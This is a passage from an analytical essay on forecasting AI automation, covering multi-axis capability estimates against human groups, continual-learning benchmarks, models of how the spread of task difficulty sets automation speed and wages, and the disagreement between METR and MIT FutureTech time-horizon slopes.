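| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1 and 2, VPCT | Above average people, near skilled generalists, below experts | Experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
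| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, hazardous chemistry and biology, FrontierMath | Probably above all nine groups (85–95%) | Already past |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists | Committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, since only older models took these tests | None |

The four axes predicted scores left out of the estimation much better than a single axis did. This is solid evidence that one dimension is too few when the data includes people, but weaker evidence that there are exactly four. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the pairs of test-taker and benchmark, about six per test-taker. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the estimation produced different axes.

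To get a stable answer, they assumed that at every ability, experts are at least as good as skilled generalists and committees are at least as good as their members. They also made the weaker assumption that each new release in a family of models tends to improve on the last. All ten runs then produced the same axes, but four placed the human groups differently while fitting the scores equally well. In those four runs, models were still below average people in fluid intelligence but would soon pass every group in agentic work. The projected dates shift by a few months to several years.

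Even the six runs that agree rest on few human scores. The data contain no subject expert's score on an abstract puzzle, so the expert level in fluid intelligence is inferred from other tests and the assumed ordering. Expert committees have scores only for difficult mathematics and for legal and financial questions, and the legal and financial scores measure how often experts agreed. This is weak evidence for when AI will match a committee at long practical tasks. The result for science rests on better data, but the benchmarks reward broad recall, so the best model's score of 81% on one chemistry test, compared with 43% for specialists, doesn't mean it was the better chemist.

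### Whether the weak spots close

If every ability keeps improving, even the weakest will eventually pass the human level. A widely shared sketch by the writer Tomas Pueyo shows human ability staying fixed while the jagged edge of AI expands until it covers everything people can do. According to *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence*, people who expect scaling to fix every problem tend to picture progress this way. They point to chess, where human participation is now a hindrance.

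Mollick replied in late 2025 that AI might become superhuman in many areas and still never fully cover what people do. His main example was learning on the job, because language models did not permanently remember new tasks and learn from them. A recent attempt to map AI's abilities had found rapid improvement in reading, mathematics and reasoning but very little in memory. In the equation above, Pueyo's outcome requires a substantial loading *λ* for every task. If a task's loading were near zero, AI would stay below the human level on it no matter how far *g* rose.

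Mollick also expects some weaknesses to disappear suddenly, because companies concentrate on whatever holds the rest of the system back. For example, AI could summarise a book for a presentation long before it could make attractive slides, which it had to build by writing code. Then Google's image model Nano Banana Pro became good enough to draw each slide as a picture. Pueyo and Mollick agree that individual weaknesses can disappear, but disagree about whether all of them will.

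AI's mathematical ability changed fastest, going from a famous weakness to one of its greatest strengths within three years. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. But a computer can check a proof, which gives developers a more exact training signal than most work does.

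Results on unfamiliar puzzles came within days of the four-axis projections. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into interactive games without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from 3 September 2026, reports a score of 62.7% with the organisation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and lets it carry notes forward. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch.

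At launch, ARC Prize also announced that Astra surpassed human performance on 96% of the levels. Marcus (2026), who quotes the announcement in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was impressed but expected many problems on open-ended real tasks. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles scored 91.25% in the contest results of 4 December, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The average person who took ARC-AGI-2 scored about 60%, though under different conditions. Abstract puzzles therefore no longer look like a lasting weakness, at least for models with suitable software around them.

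Working out the rules of a game in one session is still much easier than getting better at a job over months. Researchers call the latter continual learning and have disagreed for some time about how hard it is. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Patel and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever saw it as a major obstacle, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more hopeful.

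Today's agents mostly learn by keeping notes, files and past conversations, while the model stays the same. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, measured how much this helps. They gave five agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, sequences of related machine-learning problems, with a default limit of 30 minutes per problem. One copy of each agent kept everything from earlier problems, and another started each problem afresh.

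A quarter of the way through the time limit, the copies with memory led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. At the deadline they led by 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead. The agents had evidently remembered something useful, but it saved time more than it improved the final result. The test may also understate the value of experience, since experience gives little advantage on a task where a newcomer can catch up in half an hour.

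*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) uses tasks where a newcomer should be at a lasting disadvantage. Agents have to discover hidden regularities that their original training could not have taught them, such as an opponent's strategy or the dynamics of a disease outbreak. This helps separate learning from existing ability, because otherwise a stronger model could do better without learning anything. *Continual Learning Bench* reports that agents frequently inferred too much from their most recent observations.

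*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is the closest test to ordinary employment. It has 120 sequences of five assignments, drawn from 89 professional roles. In one sequence, an engineer compares two versions of a processor design, diagnoses a fault, repairs it, prepares a security review and writes a notice for customers. Agents keep their notes between assignments and must pass each one to reach the next. With one chance to revise failed work, the best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the sequences.

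Those scores are low, but they are weak evidence about learning. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment would pass 46% of them and complete 24% of the sequences, which is almost the same as the actual result. The later assignments are harder, so an agent could be learning and still not pass more often. Each assignment also has about 27 criteria on average, and an agent fails if it misses even one. None of these comparisons includes people doing the same work, so they cannot show how far the agents are behind human learners.

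Late-2026 evidence supports Mollick on learning for now, but doesn't suggest that the weakness is permanent. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still considers poor learning a real limit on AI's usefulness, and says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't replace a video editor. But Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, because AI that is good at AI research could find the missing learning methods. This would turn a narrow strength into a general one, but it depends on research that nobody has yet fully automated.

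Physical skill, the weakness Moravec originally identified, also remains unsolved. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil predicted that in 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

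## What a general factor implies for the order and speed of automation

Erdil's forecast leaves thirteen years between AI that can beat any video game and AI that can do all human work. Anyone who knows how strongly AI skills correlate may find that gap surprisingly long. The reasoning behind the surprise usually has four steps:

1. Models that are better at one skill tend to be better at others.
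2. So AI's skills improve together.
3. So AI reaches human level at most tasks at about the same time.
4. So automation will be sudden.

The evidence for the first statement is strong. The second mostly holds too, because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, although developers have pushed mathematics ahead of the rest. But the third doesn't follow from the second. Even if AI improves at the same rate on every task, it will be able to automate the easiest tasks well before the hardest. The length of that delay depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty and how fast AI improves.

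AI could also reach human level at many tasks at once without correlated skills. Developers could train a thousand unrelated skills separately and happen to perfect them all in the same year, and automation could then be sudden. The fourth statement doesn't follow from the third alone, because firms adopt a technology only when it is worth the cost and disruption.

### How the spread of difficulty sets the pace

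To put numbers on this, suppose that every task has a difficulty on the same scale as AI's capability, and that AI can do the task once its capability passes that difficulty. Capability grows by *g* points a year. (Here *g* stands for growth, not for the psychologists' general factor.) The difficulties follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, so a fifth of all tasks lie more than 0.84*s* below the average and another fifth lie more than 0.84*s* above it. To go from 20% of tasks to 80%, capability has to cover the distance between those two points:

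years from 20% to 80% = (0.84*s* + 0.84*s*) / *g* = 1.68 *s*/*g*

With growth of 10 points a year, this gives:

| Spread of difficulty | From 20% to 80% of tasks | From 5% to 95% | Tasks added in the busiest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 10 | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 38% |
| *s* = 30 | 5.0 years | 9.9 years | 13% |
| *s* = 10, plus task-specific offsets of 20 | 3.8 years | 7.4 years | 18% |

With no offsets, there is a perfect single factor whether the spread is 10 or 30. One number describes each model completely, so a model that is better at one task is better at all of them. The correlations are identical for both spreads, but automation takes three times as long with a spread of 30 as with a spread of 10.

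The last row allows for models that are better at some tasks and worse at others than their general level suggests. Each task gets an offset, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, which moves the point at which a company's models can do it. Independent spreads combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the effective spread is √(10² + 20²), or 22.4.

These offsets also make the order in which tasks become automatable less predictable. On a single scale, the easier of two tasks always comes first, but with the offsets, the harder of two tasks 10 points apart in difficulty has a 36% chance of coming first.

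Scores on two tasks would still correlate at about 0.68 if a score matrix covered ten years of steady growth and every model had its own independent offset on each task. Researchers find similar correlations between real benchmarks from different fields.

The same progress can also raise performance more on some tasks than on others without weakening the correlations between them. If AI improves by 10 points a year at one task and 5 at another, gaining 30 points takes three years at the first and six at the second.

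Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At 14 points a year, the formula implies that going from 20% to 80% of tasks would take 1.2 years with a spread of 10 and 3.6 years with a spread of 30. At 6 points a year, it would take 2.8 and 8.4 years. But the index covers benchmarks, not a representative sample of paid work, so we can't use it to tell which spread is realistic. Measured success across labour-market tasks is a more direct guide to the spread.

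### Choosing between several companies' models

Employers can use one company's model for contracts and another's for code, so a task becomes automatable as soon as any model can do it.

Suppose three companies have models with the same general capability, but each model has its own independent offsets across tasks, with a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the table. The highest of three independent draws from a bell curve is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of the three models at a task is on average 17 points better than a typical one. At 10 points a year, that equals 1.7 years of progress.

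Being able to choose among different companies' models also shortens the transition, because it helps most with tasks at which a typical model is weak. AI can do 20% of tasks 1.3 years sooner than with one company's models, and 80% about 2.1 years sooner, so the time between these two points falls from 3.8 to 3.0 years.

The benefit depends on the companies having different strengths. If their offsets have a correlation *r*, the gain in points is

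0.85 × 20 × √(1 − *r*)

At a correlation of 0.75, the gain is half as large as with independent offsets, and at 1 it disappears. So as long as each company's average capability stays the same, AI as a whole can do more when the correlation between companies is weaker. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the four-step argument.

Ho and colleagues found in late 2025 that the ten best models, including models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of one another on their scale of general capability. The best score rises by 0.55 units a year, so the companies were only months apart. But Claude did better than predicted at coding, and Gemini did better than predicted at images. An employer choosing among these models would probably have gained more from matching the model to the task than from picking the one with the highest general score.

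The calculation assumes that employers know which model is best at each task, so it tends to overstate the benefit of choosing between models. Each additional company also adds less than the one before. Two companies add 0.56 standard deviations, three add 0.85, and ten add only 1.54. If every company's models are weak at the same thing, such as physical work, choosing between them doesn't help.

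### Task complexity and wages

Some economic forecasts also put all human work on a single scale of difficulty. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) breaks jobs down into very small tasks. Teaching economics, for example, involves recalling theories, preparing slides and reading students' faces. The paper ranks these tasks by complexity, preferably measured by how much computation a machine needs to do them. It treats new jobs as new combinations of the same tasks, so new occupations don't change the ranking.

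People can do every task in the ranking, but machines can do only those below a certain threshold. The threshold grows exponentially, so it rises by the same amount each year on a logarithmic scale, as capability does in the formula above. The outcome depends on how complexity is distributed across tasks, especially at the upper end.

An invented economy shows how wages respond. It has one unit of labour and four of capital, and a unit of either does the same amount of work on any task that machines can do. As in Korinek and Suh's model, the tasks are complements, so plenty of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. (The elasticity of substitution is 0.5.)

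| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| 80% or more | 5.0 | 1.0 |

At first, automation raises wages. Machines take over some tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and the work that only people can do becomes the scarce input. Later that work becomes less scarce, because the same number of people share fewer tasks. The wage falls by half as the share of tasks automated rises from 70% to 80%, even though a fifth of all tasks still need a person. At 80%, labour is no scarcer than capital, and a worker earns only what a unit of capital earns.

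That turning point depends on the amount of capital. With 19 units of capital for each unit of labour, it would come at 95% instead of 80%. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. They consider two possibilities for the upper end of the scale:

- *Bounded complexity.* Human brains have finite computing power, so there may be a most complex task that people can do. Once the threshold passes it, machines can do everything, and wages collapse however much people save and invest.
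- *Unbounded complexity.* Some tasks always remain for people. If enough of them are very complex, wages can rise forever. If too few are, wages eventually collapse even though automation is never complete.

In their "business-as-usual" scenario, task complexity is unbounded and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Going from 80% to 95% of tasks automated takes exactly as long as going from 20% to 80%, because each step cuts the remaining tasks to a quarter. Output and wages both keep rising at roughly the pace of the past century in advanced countries. In two other scenarios, complexity is bounded, and machines can do every task within 20 years in one and within 5 in the other. Output grows about ten times as fast, but wages collapse as full automation approaches.

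In a fourth scenario, AI automates many tasks in a burst but leaves a long tail of harder ones, which could happen if it quickly took over most office work. Wages collapse after the burst, then recover once enough new capital has built up to make labour scarce again. Workers could therefore suffer badly even if automation is far from complete.

All four scenarios have a single ordering of tasks, so the ordering doesn't explain their differences. Korinek and Suh chose the distributions to illustrate the possibilities, and took the 5- and 20-year timelines from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate of when AI might match people at everything. The scenarios show what would follow from each distribution of difficulty, but they are not evidence about which distribution is right.

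Society can also add to the upper end of the scale by choosing to reserve some jobs for humans. If people insist on human priests and judges, that work stays with humans even when machines could do it. Korinek and Suh find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing after full automation becomes technically possible.

### Estimates of the compute gap

To measure how widely tasks vary in difficulty, Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, tried to estimate how much more training AI would need to do all cognitive tasks than to do 20% of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. AI counted as able to do a task if firms could profitably hand it over within a year of making that a priority. By this standard, Davidson thought the AI of 2023 could do less than 1% of cognitive tasks.

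Davidson's unit was effective compute, the number of operations used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result with half the operations doubles effective compute. His best guess was that AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to do all tasks as to do 20% of them, a gap of four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). He thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible.

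As with the bell curve of difficulties, the time needed is distance divided by speed. Davidson's estimates changed considerably as the calculation became more detailed:

| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Four orders of magnitude at 0.5 a year | 8 |
| More detailed model of human investment | about 12 |
| The same model, with AI speeding up research and the economy | about 5 |
| Median after allowing for uncertainty in the inputs | about 3 |

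In 80% of the simulations behind that median, the answer lay between 0.8 and 12.5 years. Each simulated AI has a single level of capability and all tasks have a single order, so the four-step argument implies sudden automation in every run. But the results vary widely, mostly because the distance and speed differ between runs.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson's median date for AI able to do all cognitive tasks was 2043, whereas Patel now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. The method also drew criticism because some of its evidence for a small gap, such as comparisons between chimpanzee and human brains, treated intelligence as a single scale. If AI is much better at some tasks than at others, relative to people, it could automate the first 20% long before the rest.

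A critic who read the model's code found another problem. The code calculated the compute needed to automate any share of tasks from only two numbers, the requirement for 100% and the gap between 20% and 100%. If someone raises Davidson's estimate for 100% a thousandfold but leaves the estimate for 20% unchanged, the formula lowers the requirement for the easiest 5% to about a twelfth of its old value, and AI can do 6% of tasks about two and a half years sooner. In the model, investment surges when AI reaches that 6%, so an assumption about the hardest tasks changes the whole forecast.

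The same critic questioned the model's prediction that, if the hardest task stays equally difficult, a slower transition means AI can do everything sooner. This happens in the model because a wider gap puts useful AI on the market earlier, and that AI then speeds up research. But the cause of a slow transition may also hold back research. If the harder tasks need data that nobody has, for instance, investors may lose interest, and the transition could start and end later.

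Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI affects the world economy, kept Davidson's idea of a compute gap but simplified the distribution. It assumes that AI could already do 10% of tasks and that the share stays there until effective compute reaches a starting point. From then on, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of tasks, until AI can do all of them:

share = 10% + 90% × (log *C* − log *C*₀) / (log *T* − log *C*₀)

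*C* is effective compute, *C*₀ is the starting point, and *T* is the amount needed to do every task. By default, *T* is 10³⁶·⁵ operations, and the largest training run at the start of 2025 is 5 × 10²⁵, or about 10²⁵·⁷, which is 10.8 orders of magnitude smaller. The gap between *C*₀ and *T* is 55% of that distance, or 5.9 orders of magnitude, so each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another 15% of tasks. Going from 20% to 100% of tasks takes 5.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 200,000, compared with Davidson's factor of 10,000.

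This larger gap comes from even rougher evidence. *GATE* takes the value of *T* from an earlier forecast based partly on the human brain and evolution. It bases the starting point on predictions that AI could automate many tasks within a decade, and adds a decade of growth in compute at recent rates. The default spread of difficulty therefore partly reflects a forecast about timing rather than a measurement of how much tasks differ. Users can set the gap to between 40% and 80% of the distance, or 4.3 to 8.6 orders of magnitude with the default *T*.

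The model also allows AI to do some tasks with less training than they would normally need, at a higher running cost. By default, using 100 times as much computation on a task can make up for ten times less training. At most, this lets AI do tasks that would otherwise need about 300 times as much training compute. Running costs also rise by a factor of a billion from the easiest task to the hardest, even for fully trained AI. AI can therefore become able to do a task well before automating it makes financial sense.

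*GATE* lists its single dimension of tasks among its limitations. It doesn't distinguish manual from cognitive tasks, or routine from varied ones, and it doesn't allow for new tasks. If physical work were on a separate scale, AI could reach the end of one scale while still near the beginning of the other.

Since 2023, researchers have learned much more about the speed of AI progress than about the size of the gap it has to cross. In Ho and colleagues' estimates, a tenfold increase in training compute raised capability by about 0.39 units within families of Meta's Llama models. Progress of 0.55 units a year is therefore equivalent to about 1.4 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year, nearly three times the average in Davidson's simple calculation. The estimate ranges from 1.2 to 2.0 depending on the model family. At 1.4 orders of magnitude a year, AI would cross the gap in 2.8 years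 if Davidson's guess at its size is right, and in 3.7 years if *GATE*'s is.

### Whether general scores give warning

A general score would give useful warning if it showed which abilities AI was about to gain. In 2023, a critic of this idea argued that no "AI IQ" can give that warning, because AI's abilities have always arrived in an order people didn't expect. People once considered chess and logic the height of thinking, and then language and art. Computers mastered them without becoming capable of everything else. By 2023, image models could produce near-photographic pictures of people but still made mistakes such as adding extra fingers, and chatbots that wrote fluent essays couldn't count the letters in a word. GPT-3 also surprised researchers with abilities that GPT-2 lacked.

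These examples are good evidence against using human intuition to predict the order of automation, but not against a general factor, which describes how models differ from one another rather than from people. As one reply pointed out, the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 supports a general factor, because many abilities improved together while the developers worked on something else. Chess programs are weak evidence either way, since most of them could not attempt the other tasks.

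The same reply also argued that the more someone believes in a general factor, the less confident they should be that a limited incident will warn the world before AI becomes dangerous. Some people expect such a warning because, for example, AI that can find a few flaws in common software might appear well before AI that can break into most of the internet. But if all abilities rise together, the dangerous ones may arrive along with the harmless ones.

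That reply also leaves out the spread of difficulty. Suppose the more dangerous ability is 15 points harder than the one that would serve as a warning, and capability rises by 10 points a year. With a perfect single factor, the warning always comes 18 months ahead. If the two abilities were only 2 points apart, it would come about ten weeks ahead. A strong general factor makes the order reliable, but how much time people have depends on the gap in difficulty and how fast capability rises.

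A weaker general factor makes the warning less reliable. If each ability has an independent offset of 20 points, the warning still comes 18 months ahead on average, but there is a 30% chance that the dangerous ability comes first. A general score is then a poor warning of any particular danger, and direct tests of the dangerous ability are more useful.

### Capability has no natural unit

All these calculations treat capability as rising by a certain number of points a year. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that capability has no good unit. A degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody knows whether a point on an AI scale always represents the same increase in ability. If one pupil answers six out of ten maths questions correctly and another answers four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but not 50% better.

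Different scales give very different pictures of the same progress. METR's measure of task length put Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719 minutes. As Lewis points out, if capability were proportional to minutes, that one update would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On Ho and colleagues' scale, capability rises by a steady 0.55 units a year, which by their conversion means a 7.6-fold increase in task length every year.

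Distances on the Epoch Capabilities Index depend on the S-shaped curve that turns benchmark scores into capability. A different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others but leave the order of the models mostly unchanged. Lewis finds that even replacing every score with the model's rank makes little difference, since scores and ranks correlate at about 0.97.

But the date on which a task becomes automatable does not depend on the unit. Suppose we replace capability *C* and difficulty *d* with *h*(*C*) and *h*(*d*), where *h* is any function that always rises. Then

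*C* > *d* exactly when *h*(*C*) > *h*(*d*)

Converting AI capability and task difficulty to a new scale doesn't change the date when AI can first do a task. For example, suppose capability rises from 10 to 20 to 30 to 40 points in successive years. On a second scale that doubles with every 10 points, the same models score 2, 4, 8 and 16. A task with a difficulty of 30 on the first scale has a difficulty of 8 on the second, so the third year's model is the first to reach it on both. The time between dates doesn't change either. If 20% of tasks are automatable in one year and 80% five years later, that transition takes five years whichever scale is used.

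The spread and the growth rate each depend on the unit, but multiplying every score by ten makes both ten times larger and leaves *s*/*g* unchanged. After a more complicated transformation, difficulties may no longer follow a bell curve or growth may no longer be steady. The formula then changes, but the dates stay the same. The spread of difficulty is therefore clearest in years, as the time between automating the easier tasks and automating the harder ones.

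Forecasts are more vulnerable to the choice of scale because they usually assume that something will keep growing in a straight line. In the example, suppose capability rose from 10 to 20 in the past year and the task has a difficulty of 40. At 10 points a year, capability would reach 40 in two more years. On the doubling scale, capability rose from 2 to 4 and the task is at 16, so at 2 points a year it would take six. The actual date doesn't depend on the scale, but the forecasts differ by four years because each assumes that a different measure of capability grows at a constant rate.

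Uncertainty about the unit also makes it harder to tell whether progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 units a year afterwards. But when they tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Lewis suspects that part of the change comes from the tests. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 often involve mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models, and they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. If the suspicion is right, it would be a mistake to halve the estimated transition time because the measured growth rate of *g* has doubled.

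One way to avoid such disputes is to record when AI first does each task to a fixed standard. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* recommends tracking such milestones and testing how well researchers can predict the order in which AI will reach them. These tests would also show whether a single ordering is realistic. In the essay's example from FrontierMath, one Gemini 3 model solved about 60% of the problems in the three easier tiers and 5% of those in the hardest, while another solved about 40% and 20%. The tiers reflect how hard the problems are for people, so a different ranking might fit the models better. But no single ranking could explain why one model did better in the easier tiers and the other did better in the hardest.

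## Gradual or abrupt gains across labour-market tasks

FrontierMath's tiers rank problems by how hard mathematicians find them, so they can't be used to compare the difficulty of a proof with that of a sales letter. Studies of paid work need a measure of difficulty that applies to every occupation, and they usually use the time a task takes a person. Researchers can then plot AI's success rate against task length to see whether AI is improving at a few tasks at a time or at nearly all of them together.

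MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls these two patterns "crashing waves" and "rising tides". In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from failing to succeeding at a narrow set of tasks, while its performance on other tasks hardly changes. In a rising tide, it gets somewhat better at a broad range of tasks every year. The affected workers get little warning of a crashing wave but several years' warning of a rising tide. However, they can't escape a rising tide by moving to other text-based work, because AI is improving there too.

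### How the slope separates waves from tides

The group describes the relationship between success and task length with a logistic curve:

success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*α* + *β* log₁₀ *T*)))

*T* is the time the task takes a person, *α* is the model's general level, and *β* is the success-duration slope. The sum *α* + *β* log₁₀ *T* is the log-odds of success, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the success rate to the failure rate. It is 0 at a success rate of 50%, 0.41 at 60% and 1.39 at 80%. Making a task ten times longer adds *β* to the log-odds, so AI does worse on longer tasks when *β* is negative.

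Suppose two models each succeed at half of one-hour tasks, and both improve until they succeed at half of ten-hour tasks. One has a steep slope of −4 and the other a shallow slope of −0.27.

| Time the task takes a person | Steep slope, before → after | Shallow slope, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 98% → 100% | 57% → 63% |
| 3 hours | 13% → 89% | 47% → 54% |
| 100 hours | 0% → 2% | 37% → 43% |

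With the steep slope, nearly all the gains are on tasks of a few hours, because the model could already do the shortest tasks and still can't do the longest. With the shallow slope, the same tenfold increase in task length adds six or seven percentage points on tasks of every length.

### Sixty thousand ratings by workers

To find out which pattern fits paid work, the MIT researchers started from the US Labor Department's O*NET database, which lists the tasks in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to pick out the tasks where a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%. They then used GPT-5 to turn each task into scenarios of about 150 words that contained all the necessary information and required a written answer. The researchers collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

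People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. They also estimated how long each task would take a person. The median estimate was 2.75 hours, and the middle 80% ran from half an hour to 25 hours. By July 2026, the study had more than 60,000 ratings, covering 6,648 tasks and 12,078 scenarios.

Workers rated 60% of the answers 7 or higher, where 7 means minimally sufficient and usable without edits. They judged 49.7% to be at least as good as an average worker's and 27% to be superior.

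The slope for minimally sufficient answers was −0.27, which means that if the success rate were 60% on tasks of one length, it would be 53.4% on tasks ten times longer. Across 22 groups of occupations, the slope ranged from −0.39 in personal care and service to 0.21 in farming, fishing and forestry, though the farming estimate is based on only 175 ratings and the true slope could easily be negative. In half of the groups, the slope was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

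Larger models did better than smaller ones mainly on short tasks. Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount in log-odds at every task length, so the curve of success against length moved up without changing its slope. The gains were also similar in most groups of occupations. This similarity across occupations is the best evidence for a tide, because a wave confined to one kind of office work should have produced a much larger gain there.

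### Why rapid growth in task length means slow gains in success

The MIT researchers also calculated that the length of tasks the best models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. Yet the best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose only from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

These figures are consistent because the slope is shallow. Doubling a task's length increases log₁₀ *T* by 0.30, which lowers the log-odds of success by 0.27 × 0.30, or about 0.08. AI therefore has to improve by only 0.08 in log-odds to do tasks twice as long at the same success rate. A doubling time of 2.7 months means 4.4 doublings a year, which is a yearly gain of about 0.36 in log-odds.

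Multiplying this by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate, converts it into percentage points. At a 60% success rate, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.24, so success rises at about 8.7 points a year. The gains shrink as success rises, so after a full year the success rate is 68%.

The MIT researchers warn that if the curve were almost flat, even a tiny improvement would produce a very short doubling time. They prefer to measure progress by the success rate. Task length also depends heavily on the success rate required. In early 2024, the best models could do 90-minute tasks at 60% success, but at 80% success they never managed tasks longer than about five minutes during the study.

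If the trend continues, by 2030 the models would produce minimally sufficient answers to most of these tasks 88 to 97% of the time, answers of average quality 85 to 96% of the time, and answers of superior quality 78 to 91% of the time. Near-perfect success at average quality might take until 2035.

### METR's steeper curve

The best-known measurements of task length come from METR, which describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR times skilled contractors, who have about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks. The AI models work as agents over many steps and attempt each task six times, and software checks the results.

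METR fits the same kind of logistic curve as the MIT researchers, but its curve is much steeper. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The first horizon is 5.5 times as long as the second, a difference of 0.74 on a log₁₀ scale, and the log-odds of success differ by 1.39. The slope is therefore about −1.9 (−1.39/0.74), seven times as steep as in the MIT study.

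The MIT researchers got a slope of −1.08 when they reanalysed METR's original data. Pooling the models probably explains much of the difference, since each model's success drops off at a different task length and averaging the curves produces a gentler slope. But pooling doesn't explain the shallow slope in the MIT researchers' own data, because most models had similarly shallow curves individually.

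The pace of improvement also differs. METR (2026) estimated in January that horizons had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019 and every 130.8 days, or 4.3 months, since 2023. Combined with GPT-5's slope, the faster rate gives this comparison:

| | MIT FutureTech | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | −0.27 | −1.9 |
| Time for task length to double | 2.7 months | 4.3 months |
| Gain in log-odds per year | 0.36 | 1.6 |
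| Success one year after reaching 60% | 68% | 88% |
| Years from 20% to 80% success at a fixed length | 7.7 | 1.8 |

METR's task lengths double more slowly than those in the MIT results, but success on tasks of any given length rises more than four times as fast. The last row shows how abrupt the change is for tasks of one length. The change is more like a wave in METR's figures than in the MIT results, but it still takes nearly two years, and tasks ten times longer follow about 14 months behind.

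METR's latest time-horizon estimates are much less certain than the slope of their trend. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Estimates at this length are also more sensitive to how the data are analysed. METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons, and the fix cut some of them by 20%.

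METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the horizons of individual models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were consistently too long or too short by as much as two people's times typically differ, the horizons would be wrong by more than a factor of two.

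### Why the two slopes disagree

Subject matter alone can't explain the disagreement between METR and the MIT study. METR mostly tests software work, while the MIT study covers occupations from management to nursing, but the slope for computer and mathematical occupations in the MIT data is only −0.29. METR's very short tasks, some of which take people only seconds, can't explain the disagreement either. When the MIT researchers removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, the slope changed only from −1.08 to −0.99.

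Mistakes in the estimated task lengths are a more plausible cause. If some tasks rated as ten hours take two, long and short tasks get mixed together and the curve flattens. The MIT researchers calculate that the median error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to flatten the slope from −1.08 to −0.27. They consider errors that large implausible.

A simpler calculation gives a much smaller factor. Random error shrinks a slope roughly in proportion to the share of the estimates' variance that is real, so shrinking it to a quarter of its true size would require three quarters of the variance to be error. Given how widely the workers' estimates vary, the median error would then be a factor of about 2.5. People guessing the length of a task from a 150-word description could easily be that far off. The true lengths of the middle 80% of tasks would differ by a factor of about 7, rather than the estimated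 50. Error in the estimates could therefore explain more of the gap than the MIT researchers allow.

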